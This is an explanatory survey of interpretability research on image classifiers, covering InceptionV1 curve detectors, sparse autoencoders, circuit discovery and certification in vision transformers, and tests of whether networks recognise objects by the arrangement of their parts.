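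As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a unit detects an upright arch by checking three positions, on the left, in the middle and on the right. At each position, earlier units detect lines that rise, lie flat or fall from left to right, and each outputs 1 when its line is present. The arch detector gives a weight of +2 to a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It gives −2 to a falling line on the left and to a rising line on the right, and 0 to everything else. It adds the weights of the lines that are present and subtracts 3, and any negative result becomes zero.

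| Stimulus | Left | Middle | Right | Total minus 3 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | +2 | +2 | +2 | 3 | 3 |
| Arch that levels off | +2 | +2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat line | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Rising line | +2 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Bowl (upside-down arch) | −2 | +2 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Mesh with every line at every position | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The results follow the same order as the photographs for unit 379. A good curve scores highest, followed by an imperfect curve, straight lines, and finally a curve facing the wrong way. The last row shows why the unit needs inhibition. With only the positive weights, the mesh would score 3, the same as a clean arch, and the unit would respond to any busy texture.

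InceptionV1 repeats this kind of step over several layers. Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in four consecutive layers, the third of which is mixed3b. The units in the first two layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. This response is gone by mixed3b, as expected if opposing detectors inhibit each other. Later units combine the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces, so they also function as curve detectors in the rest of the network.

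Olah and colleagues acknowledge a long tail of smaller weights whose role they do not understand. They argue that if anything other than curves activates the curve detectors, it must be rare or have a weak effect.

### The hand-built replacement

If the explanation is right, someone who knows it should be able to build curve detectors without copying the trained weights. The team built such detectors by setting every weight by hand. *Curve Circuits* reports that they respond to drawn curves in approximately the same way as the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

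Rebuilding the circuit by hand is the most demanding of the tests, because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working detectors. The circuit is also fairly large, with around 50,000 weights. But the hand-built version does not tolerate changes in colour and texture the way the original does. The test therefore confirms the account of how the network detects a curve's shape, but does not fully explain how the network recognises that shape in a photograph.

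*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes the next step, in which the researchers spliced the rebuilt part into the model. The natural measure of success is how much of the classifier's lost accuracy the replacement restores. If, to use invented figures, accuracy fell from 70% to 66% without the ten original units and returned to 69% with the hand-built ones, the replacement would have restored three quarters of the loss. Comparing the two versions on drawn curves cannot measure this share, because later layers may depend on how the original units respond to textured photographs, where the two versions differ most. A match on drawn curves alone is therefore strong evidence about the mechanism but only indirect evidence about the classifier's behaviour, under the definition of faithfulness for circuits.

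### The car detector

The curve circuit is easy to follow because each of its main parts has one function. InceptionV1's car circuit loses this property after a middle layer, mixed4c, where a clean car detector is followed by units that mainly detect dogs.

The network had a clean car detector before it mixed cars with dogs, which Olah and colleagues take as evidence that the mixing is useful to the network, presumably because it saves units. If the two had been mixed from the start, the network might simply have failed to separate them. If the mixing is useful, better training or a closer look would not be enough to make polysemantic units disappear.

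Olah and colleagues considered whether the unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars only looks polysemantic because people have missed what its images have in common. Its visualisations show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bodywork separately, with no sign of a shared feature. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) supplies evidence that does not depend on interpreting pictures, from a unit that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. The researchers removed connections from the network while preserving the unit's activations for one of the two kinds of image, then did the same for the other.

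The two reduced circuits were separable. As a control, the researchers split the terrier and cylinder images into two random halves and extracted a circuit for each. These circuits overlapped heavily, so the pruning method did not cause the separation. For this unit at least, the responses to terriers and cylinders come through different routes in the network. This is encouraging for circuit analysis, since it shows that researchers can sometimes separate the meanings that a single unit combines. However, they need to know both meanings in advance and have a set of images for each.

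### How far the success extends

Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because they are easy to study. Curves are simple to draw, the units are only a few layers from the pixels, and most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, which are only slightly simpler. The choice made sense for persuading sceptics that any meaningful units exist, but it makes curve detectors a poor sample of the network's units. The most laborious experiments with photographs also covered only one of the ten curve detectors.

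InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to *Thread*, the introduction to the series (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020). The ten curve detectors are about 0.1% of them. The researchers expected to need a week to understand these ten units but spent months on them. Even at one month per ten units, which is faster than they managed, the whole network would take 1,000 months, or more than 80 years.

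The researchers object to this kind of calculation, saying that they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance and that visualisations and natural exemplars usually reveal a unit's main function within seconds. The Tübingen experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people did much worse when the test photographs were less extreme. A first impression may therefore be correct but reveal little about most of what the unit does. The researchers spent their months of work on the curve units studying that remaining behaviour.

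Symmetry also made curves unusually easy to explain. The weights of each curve detector are roughly a rotated copy of the others' weights, so understanding one detector largely explains all ten, along with many of the earlier units that feed them. The dog-head circuit has a simpler symmetry, between heads facing left and right, which saves much less work. Dog-head detectors are also harder to test, because researchers can't just draw a few thousand arcs as they can for curves. Olah and colleagues suggest generating controlled images from a three-dimensional model of a dog, but describe several of their methods as a lot of effort for features of this kind.

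It is less clear what a unit detects even one layer beyond mixed3b. Unit 406 in layer mixed4a looks like a curve detector with odd extra responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues therefore prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles, though they accept that this is a judgement call.

The team's discovery of high-low frequency detectors is one good reason not to dismiss the curve circuit as a special case. These units respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, and seem to help detect the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Nobody had predicted them, so researchers can use these methods to find things they did not expect. Olah and colleagues say that all seven of their lines of evidence can be adapted to these units. But these units are also in the early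 layers, and nobody has documented a late-layer circuit in comparable detail.

### Explanations that could fail

The curve work matters partly as an example of how to test an explanation. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that the field relied too much on intuition, with single-neuron studies as one of their main examples. They wanted researchers to use intuition to form hypotheses, then state each one clearly enough that an experiment could refute it.

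Olah and colleagues made a similar case in the same year, arguing that statements about a whole network are hard to formulate precisely, so researchers tend to ask whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is true. Claims about small circuits avoid this problem because researchers can test them by editing weights. The evidence for curve detectors varies in how well it meets this standard. The drawn curves, the rotation test and the hand-built units could all have failed to support the claim. So could the visualisation and the photographs that activated the units most strongly, but these probably gave the team the idea that the units detect curves, so they cannot independently confirm it.

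*Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* proposes a broader test. Researchers who have studied a network's internals would predict its outputs on new inputs, and a randomly assigned control group would try to predict the same outputs without that access. If the first group did no better, their account of the network would have added nothing, however convincing it seemed. The post suggests asking about ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and about where a model will fail.

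The same post describes a 2020 experiment that shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask people whether an explanation helps. Hase and colleagues gave 32 students four kinds of explanation for two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted incomes from tabular data. Only one method significantly improved the students' predictions, and only for one of the models. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not indicate whether it had helped them. Neither model classified images, and the explanations were not circuits, but there is no obvious reason why people would be better at judging whether a well-drawn circuit diagram had helped them.

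The post also suggests that few academics followed up the circuits work because it is slow and difficult, and because its stories and pictures look less rigorous than mathematics.

### Curve detectors that single units hide

The gaps between the curve detectors offered a natural test for sparse autoencoders. If InceptionV1 stores some curve features in superposition, a method that searches for directions should find orientations that no single unit covers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on five early layers to approximate each list of activations x as

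x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. A penalty on the total activity of the features pushes most of them to zero for any given image. Depending on the layer, the autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions.

Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, using the same method as Cammarata and colleagues. Some closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. This is a success for the approach, because the gaps were visible in plots published four years earlier and the autoencoder was given no information about them. The result also corrects the earlier account, since the ten units alone do not cover every orientation, though the layer as a whole comes closer.

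The autoencoders also split some units that had been hard to interpret into separate features. One early unit that Olah's team had been unable to categorise broke down into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Gorton checked features against photographs from ten levels of activation, not only the strongest, so these interpretations are more trustworthy than ones based on top images alone.

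A double-curve unit separated less cleanly. It split mainly into two single-curve features, as Gorton had hoped, and a third feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had not fully separated the unit, and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. The list of features therefore depends on a setting that the researcher chooses, much as a visualisation depends on the weight of its penalty. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count, so we don't know what share of polysemantic units would separate as well as these.

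### One continuous feature or many

A curve can have any orientation, so asking exactly how many curve detectors a layer contains is odd. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that the question arises from the mistaken assumption, built into ordinary sparse autoencoders, that every feature has a single direction. The paper proposes that some features occupy a small region of several dimensions, and that position within the region represents a property such as orientation.

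Simple trigonometry shows how ten detectors could come from one such feature. Suppose the layer records a curve's orientation θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which together mark a point on a circle. A unit that prefers orientation θ_i could then respond with

cos(θ − θ_i) = cos θ_i · cos θ + sin θ_i · sin θ

For any one unit, cos θ_i and sin θ_i are fixed weights. All ten units, and any number of others tuned to orientations between theirs, would be different weighted sums of the same two numbers. The real units peak more sharply than this simple wave, so describing them also requires components that complete several cycles per full turn.

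Fel, Jacobs and colleagues built autoencoders that group directions into blocks and switch each block on or off as a whole. Using these, they found that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from a single continuous curve feature, along with further components of the faster-varying kind. On this account, Gorton's "missing" detectors are extra samples from a continuum. An ordinary autoencoder with more features would find more of them, with no natural stopping point.

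The researchers compared block autoencoders with an ordinary autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew, including circles, spheres and rings. The block autoencoders recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each feature, and the ordinary one about 53%. This test favours the block method, because the researchers built the data by adding up the kind of features it assumes. A comparison on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, is more informative because nobody designed its features. The block method described DINOv3's activations more compactly, usually with two to four dimensions per feature, and revealed continuous features for lighting and shadows.

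### Changing a feature to see what it does

Finding a feature is only part of an explanation, because a network may represent something without using it. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) tested this by altering a classifier's weights. He trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the output of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and found features that each corresponded closely to one class. He then shrank the final weights in proportion to how much they drew on a chosen feature. When he suppressed the "church" feature, accuracy fell almost to zero on churches and barely changed on the other classes. The same approach worked on a vision transformer.

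The feature clearly affects classification, but it lies so close to the output that it may be little more than the class label. Features shared between classes had less consistent effects. Suppressing a "tower" feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and column-shaped. It hardly changed accuracy on churches, which the network can also recognise in other ways. It slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws, apparently because the network had learned to treat a tower as evidence against a chainsaw, a relationship that the photographs that activate the feature do not show.

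Gu and colleagues went a step further by changing a feature's activation and turning the result back into an image, which is how they made the altered pictures for their language-model judge. If h is the list of numbers for one image patch, z the activation of the chosen feature and w its direction, they compute

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

A γ of 1 leaves the original patch unchanged, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. A separate decoder network then reconstructs the whole image. In one case, photographs suggested that a feature was related to pale tail feathers, but it might equally have been related to the tail's position or whether the bird was flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which favoured the pale-feather interpretation.

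Such pictures helped the judge in seven of eight comparisons, though by less than two points each time. Gu and colleagues also checked whether the feature's response moved in the direction they intended. It did in 64.4% of cases for features of individual patches, compared with about half by chance, and in 87.0% for features of the summary token, which gathers information from the whole image. The reconstructed picture is therefore an unreliable guide to a single patch feature in about a third of cases, and some of its detail must come from the decoder, as with any learned image generator.

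The formula also shows how far autoencoders are from fully explaining the network. Gu and colleagues add the change to the original activations because replacing them with the autoencoder's version would introduce errors unrelated to the feature. Whatever the autoencoder fails to capture stays in h, unexplained. They also excluded common features, meaning those active on more than 0.1% of images, and features that responded largely to backgrounds.

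None of these studies recovers the kind of algorithm that *Curve Circuits* reads from the weights. Gorton found better parts for such an account but did not trace how the network computes them. Gu and colleagues come closest, by identifying which patch features support a given summary feature. They needed 32 patch features to control the summary feature more selectively than a simpler method could, and in one example the effect kept growing until they had included 128. By contrast, the curve detectors depend mainly on a few families of lines and simpler curves, which a person can keep in mind at once.

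## Class circuits in vision transformers

Researchers spent months on the curve-detector circuit, a pace too slow for a classifier with 1,000 labels. Automatic methods can search for a circuit for any label, given suitable images, but researchers developed most of these methods for language models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) adapts one of them, ACDC, to vision transformers. The adapted method, Vi-CD, finds circuits that preserve a class label with a small share of the network's connections, though it is less clear how much such circuits explain.

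### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

A vision transformer keeps a running total for each image patch, called the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each patch separately. Each head and block takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. Because the outputs are added, researchers can separate any component's input into contributions from each earlier component. Vi-CD treats the heads and blocks as points in a graph and each contribution as a connection between two of them.

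A full graph would have too many connections to test. Żukowska and colleagues therefore give all the heads in a layer a single shared input, so that a connection reaches either all of them or none. This divides the number of connections by roughly the number of heads in a layer.

To find the circuit for "zebra", they take 128 photographs of zebras that the network classifies correctly. Each has a second version in which one program has cut out the zebra and another has filled the gap with plausible background. The network processes both versions, and the researchers record what every component contributes each time. They then use activation patching. Connections in the proposed circuit carry their values from the original photograph, and all others carry their values from the version without the zebra. If r_u(x) is what component u contributes for the original image x, and x̃ is the altered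 image, the input to a later component v is

in_v = Σ over u of [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

where i_uv is 1 if the connection from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not.

Suppose a block receives 5, 2 and 1 from three earlier components when the zebra is present, and 1, 2 and 0 when it is absent. (Real contributions are lists of numbers.) If the circuit keeps only the first connection, the other two take their zebra-absent values and the total is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7, close to the intact network's 8. Removing the first connection too lowers the total to 3. The second connection contributes 2 in both cases, so removing it has no effect, even if the block could not work without that 2.

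The search starts with every connection in the circuit and tests them one at a time. If the "zebra" score hardly changes when a connection switches to its altered value, the program drops that connection for good and moves on to the next. Żukowska and colleagues call the resulting circuit faithful if

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε

Here E is the full set of connections, E_C is the set in the circuit, M is a measure of performance, and ε is the loss in performance they accept. M should differ from the score that guided the pruning, so they pruned by the class score and tested by accuracy. They set the pruning threshold separately for each class so that the circuit kept more than 80% of the network's performance. Across 20 classes in one network, these thresholds varied by more than a factor of four.

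### Small circuits with high accuracy

On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits kept almost all of the accuracy on their target class with fewer than 10% of the connections. The strongest alternative, EAP-IG, estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of measuring it, and needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. A simpler version, EAP, did little better than removing connections at random. The ranking was the same on OpenCLIP, an open version of the image and text model CLIP. Vi-CD is much slower than EAP-IG and EAP because it has to patch every connection at least once.

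A circuit with few connections can still contain a lot of computation, because each connection joins whole heads or blocks. A single feed-forward block in ViT-B has about 4.7 million weights, compared with around 50,000 in the entire curve-detector circuit. Vi-CD narrows down the routes that information takes between components, but does not explain what happens inside them.

The accuracy figures also come only from images of the target class, so a zebra circuit that labelled every picture "zebra" would score 100%. Two other results make this unlikely as a general explanation of the figures. Circuits for related classes shared more connections. For example, those for two breeds of corgi overlapped heavily, and the circuit for "revolver" was closest to those for rifles. When Żukowska and colleagues merged pairs of class circuits, the merged circuits could also tell the two classes apart without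 further training. Testing each circuit on photographs of many other classes would be a more direct check.

### Steering the circuit for an attack

In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to a picture to make the model give the wrong label. For example, a model may label a photograph of a dog as an orange if "orange" is written across it. Żukowska and colleagues searched OpenCLIP for the connections responsible, using 13 words that worked well as attacks. This time the picture with text served as the original and the picture without text as the altered version, so the search kept connections that carried the effect of the text.

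They then averaged how the text changed each component's output, which gave a direction v. To steer the model, they removed part of the output along that direction:

h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v

Here h is the component's output for one patch, c is how far h extends along v, and α is the steering strength.

| Text added to the image | Successful attacks, before → after | Accuracy on images without text, before → after |
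|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the steering strength that reduced successful attacks by 90%, so a large drop was guaranteed if any strength could achieve it. The loss of accuracy is more informative. Accuracy fell by little more than one point for text over the image, but by seven points for text along the border. When the attack used one large word, steering also raised accuracy on the attacked images from 34.7% to 50.0%.

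Steering equally large sets of random connections suppressed the attacks much less, and steering connections from outside the circuit sometimes made them more successful. The difference between circuit and random connections was smaller in a second experiment, in which OpenCLIP had to match ordinary images with captions, some of which contained added words about weapons. The model wrongly retrieved the altered captions for 11.7% of images. Steering a weapon circuit reduced this to about 5%, while steering random connections reduced it to about 9%, around 40% of the improvement from steering the circuit.

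The controls show that the chosen connections carry more of the unwanted information than other connections do, which is useful for defending the model. They don't rule out that some of this information takes routes outside the circuit. They also provide little evidence about the zebra circuit, which came from different images and a different comparison.

### Redundant routes or many explanations

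Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each class, with a new sample of 128 images each time. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits are the same size, this means that between a tenth and a quarter of each circuit's connections are missing from the other.

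The researchers think this reflects redundancy in the network. Suppose that routes A and B can each carry enough information to identify a zebra. If the program tests A first, the score stays high because B is still there, so the program removes A. It then keeps B, which is now essential. If the program had tested B first, it would have kept A. Both circuits would be faithful, but neither would show that the network has a spare route.

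The circuits may also vary because the method doesn't identify a single explanation, whatever the network is like. This is compatible with redundancy, which is one reason why several circuits can pass the same test. But if redundancy explains the variation, each circuit is a real route through the network, whereas if the variation comes from the method, some of the connections may be there only because of the sample or the settings.

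Méloux and colleagues counted the circuits that pass such a test in their tiny networks. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 circuits reproduced its output perfectly. Some of these may differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the output, so there may be fewer than 85 distinct mechanisms. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one.

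The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which had three neurons each. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of possible explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. An ImageNet classifier has to separate 1,000 classes, so the counts from tiny networks may not carry over.

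Sampling noise is another possible cause. In Vi-CD, the similarity between repeated circuits rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, which suggests that more data would remove some of the disagreement. But perfect agreement would not prove that the network has only one such circuit. A program that tests connections in the same order on the same images will find the same circuit every time, however many alternatives exist.

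Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, draw this distinction between unstable estimates and explanations that no amount of data could single out. They measured the effects of connections in the language model GPT-2 exactly, without gradient estimates, and found that the effects still varied widely between inputs. A connection's importance therefore depends partly on the examples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Vi-CD's circuits fall at or below that level, although its 20 runs used new samples instead of resampling one dataset.

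Researchers have to compare how circuits behave, as well as which connections they contain, to find out whether different circuits do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for language models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They used ACDC, the method that Vi-CD adapts, to extract 75 circuits from inputs made of rarer or more common words. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In four of the five models, the connections that most circuits shared were enough on their own to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small networks that did use two mechanisms.

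This supports the redundancy reading, since it comes from a closely related method and from changing the examples while holding the settings fixed. Circuits differ much more when the settings change. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on one task in GPT-2, and nearly half of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. The circuits' functions also agreed no more than chance would predict.

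Mahale's result probably overstates the problem for Vi-CD. A third of these circuits had only ten of the model's more than 32,000 connections, and such small circuits may not reproduce the behaviour well. Żukowska and colleagues chose thresholds that ruled out poor circuits. But they held the method fixed when they obtained their figure of 0.6 to 0.8, so two research teams who made different reasonable choices would probably agree less.

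A further test would be to remove a circuit and see whether the network still recognises the class. If it does, it must have another way to recognise it. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes this kind of test on vision transformers, measuring how far accuracy falls when researchers disable the circuits they found. Redundancy may also vary between images. In language models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are more common when the model's confidence in its answer is low. Vi-CD's class circuits come only from photographs that the network classified correctly, so they may make its processing of difficult photographs look simpler than it is.

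### Certified circuits

One response to unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that barely depend on the choice of images. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a procedure that works with any search method. For each class they start with 50 photographs, delete each one with a probability of 60%, and run the search on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times. A component that appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits is certified as part of the final circuit, and one that appears in fewer than 5% is certified as outside it. Components in between are not certified either way and are left out of the final circuit.

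The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If p is the probability of deleting an image, the chance that a random subset contains none of r particular images is p^r. Changing those r images can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p^r of the subsets. If a component wins more than a share τ of the votes, it is sure to keep a majority as long as

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, or equivalently p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

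With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.55. One change satisfies it, since 0.6 is above 0.55, but two do not, since 0.6² is 0.36. The guarantee in the main vision experiments therefore covers adding, removing or replacing a single photograph. With 1,000 photographs per class, Anani and colleagues could delete 99% of them each time and extend the guarantee to 59 changes.

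Their theorem states that every certified decision stays the same after such a change, but the proof establishes the slightly weaker claim that the majority doesn't switch sides. Suppose a component appears in 96% of the circuits, and someone replaces a photograph that was in 40% of the subsets. The component's share could fall to 56%, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would leave the component out.

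In practice the circuits are very stable. When Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random deletions, circuits for the same class had an average similarity of 0.97. On ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the best certified circuits used 34% of the channels and classified 95% of their class's photographs correctly, compared with 70% of the channels and 83% accuracy for ordinary circuits. On a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The vision experiments selected channels rather than connections, so they don't provide a guarantee for Vi-CD's connections.

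The full ResNet-101 classified only 78% of the same photographs correctly. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the network scored 7% and the certified circuits scored 94%. Żukowska and colleagues' definition would count these circuits as faithful, because it limits only how much worse than the network a circuit may perform. But a circuit does not reproduce the network's behaviour on photographs that it classifies correctly and the network misclassifies.

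Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so part of the gain may come from removing the units that support competing labels. The results on ImageNet-O also suggest this. Anani and colleagues report 98% accuracy for the certified circuits on this dataset. They describe it as a collection of objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the figure can't measure how well the circuits recognise their own class.

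In Anani and colleagues' circuit for "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces, while many that the procedure left out responded to hands and wrists. They conclude that certification removes spurious cues and brings the circuit closer to the concept. Leaving those channels out may help someone who wants a better watch detector, but it could be a mistake when explaining the classifier, because the network may use wrists to recognise watches. The guarantee covers only how the selection of channels depends on the photographs, so a stable selection can still omit something the network uses.

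### What a list of connections leaves out

Vi-CD's circuits also depend on what the researchers removed from the images. Because the altered photograph keeps its background, the search drops any connection that carries only information about the background. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits for objects. But if a classifier relies on dry grassland to recognise zebras, the zebra circuit will not show it. Replacing the background and keeping the zebra would probably produce a different circuit.

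The choice of pruning score also matters. Żukowska and colleagues preferred the target class's score to a measure that compares all the output probabilities, because the target class's score is closer to the classification decision. In Mahale's experiments, the evaluation metric affected the conclusions more than any other setting. When the metric varied, 73% of pairs of analyses led to different statements about the model, and 59% still did when every analysis used the same metric.

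Each circuit covers one class, and it is hard to tell from the connections alone how that class differs from another. Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits that distinguish two classes, such as churches and golf balls. Most of the connections in these circuits also appeared in the separate circuits for both classes. The researchers take this as evidence that the network reuses pathways. If so, much of the difference between a church and a golf ball must lie in the information passing along those pathways, which a list of connections does not describe.

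Even a complete list would not determine how the computation is done. For example, a network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It can also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either. Méloux and colleagues found an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each of their 85 perfect circuits as logical steps like these. Larger networks had far more, and none of the networks they trained had just one.

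They point out that having several incompatible explanations may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control a network. Several could work equally well for blocking typographic attacks, for example. It matters more to someone who wants to know how the network recognises a zebra, because the explanations describe different processes.

Some researchers try to describe the content of a circuit by building it from features instead of whole components. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* analyses 6,600 sparse autoencoder features and replaces the transformer's computations with simplified circuits made from them. *Inside the Visual Mind* also uses sparse autoencoders to build circuits from concepts that people can interpret. These circuits give more information about what passes between components than Vi-CD's do, but they depend on how well the autoencoder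 captures the network's activations and whether the features are labelled correctly.

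## Recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts

Visualisations of a network's "bell pepper" output often show scattered patches of green skin. These are accurate if the network recognises peppers by their skin alone, and no better method could reveal a whole pepper. But if the network also uses a pepper's overall shape, the visualisations omit something important. Researchers therefore need to know whether a network uses the arrangement of parts before they can conclude that a method has failed to show it.

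In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether 86 networks recognise objects by the arrangement of their parts, using pairs of images made from the same pieces in different places. Some networks recognised almost none of the pairs, and others came close to human performance.

### Evidence that classifiers rely on local detail

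In 2019 a team led by Robert Geirhos published a test using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People choose the shape about 95% of the time, according to Doshi and colleagues, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture on 70–80% of trials. The networks' preference became known as texture bias.

In the same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published BagNets, a family of convolutional networks whose units each respond to only a small square of the image, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. A BagNet adds up the evidence for each class from all of these squares, so it cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. Even so, the three versions correctly label 41%, 55% and 61% of ImageNet photographs. Ordinary networks may work differently, but the result means that fairly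 high accuracy on ImageNet is not evidence that a network uses arrangement.

Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested arrangement more directly in 2022. They cut silhouettes of objects in half across the middle, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the pieces. A bear seen from the side would then have its front legs under its tail, although nearly every small section of its outline would be unchanged. They concluded that deep networks "fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception". Doshi and colleagues point out that mirroring half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that a plain black silhouette can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

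Researchers still disagree about texture bias. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a network to choose between conflicting cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, although modern training methods and architectures reduce this reliance. But local shape, such as the outline of an ear, is a small detail. Whether standard convolutional networks rely more on texture or local shape, they could still make little use of where the ear is in relation to the tail.

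A network can also contain information that does not affect its answer. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) measured the shape information in networks separately from its effect on their answers. A network could represent an object's shape in its middle layers and still classify the object by texture, so a test based on labels can show only what information the network uses.

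### Two objects from the same pieces

A visual anagram is an image that shows a different object when someone rearranges its pieces. Doshi and colleagues made theirs with a diffusion model. To combine a wolf and an elephant, for example, their program estimates at each step which noise to remove to make the canvas look more like a wolf. It also makes the same kind of estimate for a rearranged copy of the canvas, to make that copy look more like an elephant. It then moves the second estimate back into the original order, combines it with the first, and updates the canvas. The finished picture is a four-by-four grid of square pieces that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

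The researchers asked the diffusion model for paintings in black paint on a grey background, which keeps colour and surface much the same throughout. They made 72 pairs from nine categories: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. They scored each category by an ImageNet classifier's highest score among the classes in that category, such as five kinds of cat, and took the highest-scoring category as the classifier's answer.

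Their measure, the Configural Shape Score, is the share of pairs in which the network labels both images correctly:

CSS = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[ f(x_i) = y_i and f(x′_i) = y′_i ]

Here N is the number of pairs, x_i and x′_i are the two images in a pair, y_i and y′_i are their correct labels, and f gives the network's predicted label. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if both predictions are correct and 0 otherwise. With C categories, random guessing gets both right with probability 1/C², which is 1/81, or about 1.2%, for nine categories. A network that was completely insensitive to arrangement would score zero, because it would give both images the same label and the correct labels always differ.

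Doshi and colleagues also tested people, who saw each of the 144 images for three quarters of a second, then visual noise for half a second, and then chose one of nine icons. The paper shows the human score only as a dashed line on a chart, without giving a figure, and reports that the best networks approached it. The researchers call the human score an approximate baseline, and people might have done better with more time.

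### How the networks scored

| Network | How it learned | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Labels | 41.38% | 2.78% |
| BagNet-17 | Labels | 55.08% | 1.38% |
| BagNet-33 | Labels | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | – | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 74.96% | 77.78% |
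| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | – | 77.78% |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the one trained with captions recognised more than three times as many pairs as the other. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts.

InceptionV1, the network that researchers have visualised most, is not among the 86. It is a convolutional network trained on labels, like ResNet-50, so it may well have a low score too. If so, the scattered pieces in older visualisations are more plausible as a fair picture of what such networks respond to. But a network with a low score can still respond to some arrangements. InceptionV1's car detector, for example, responds to windows above wheels, an arrangement on a smaller scale.

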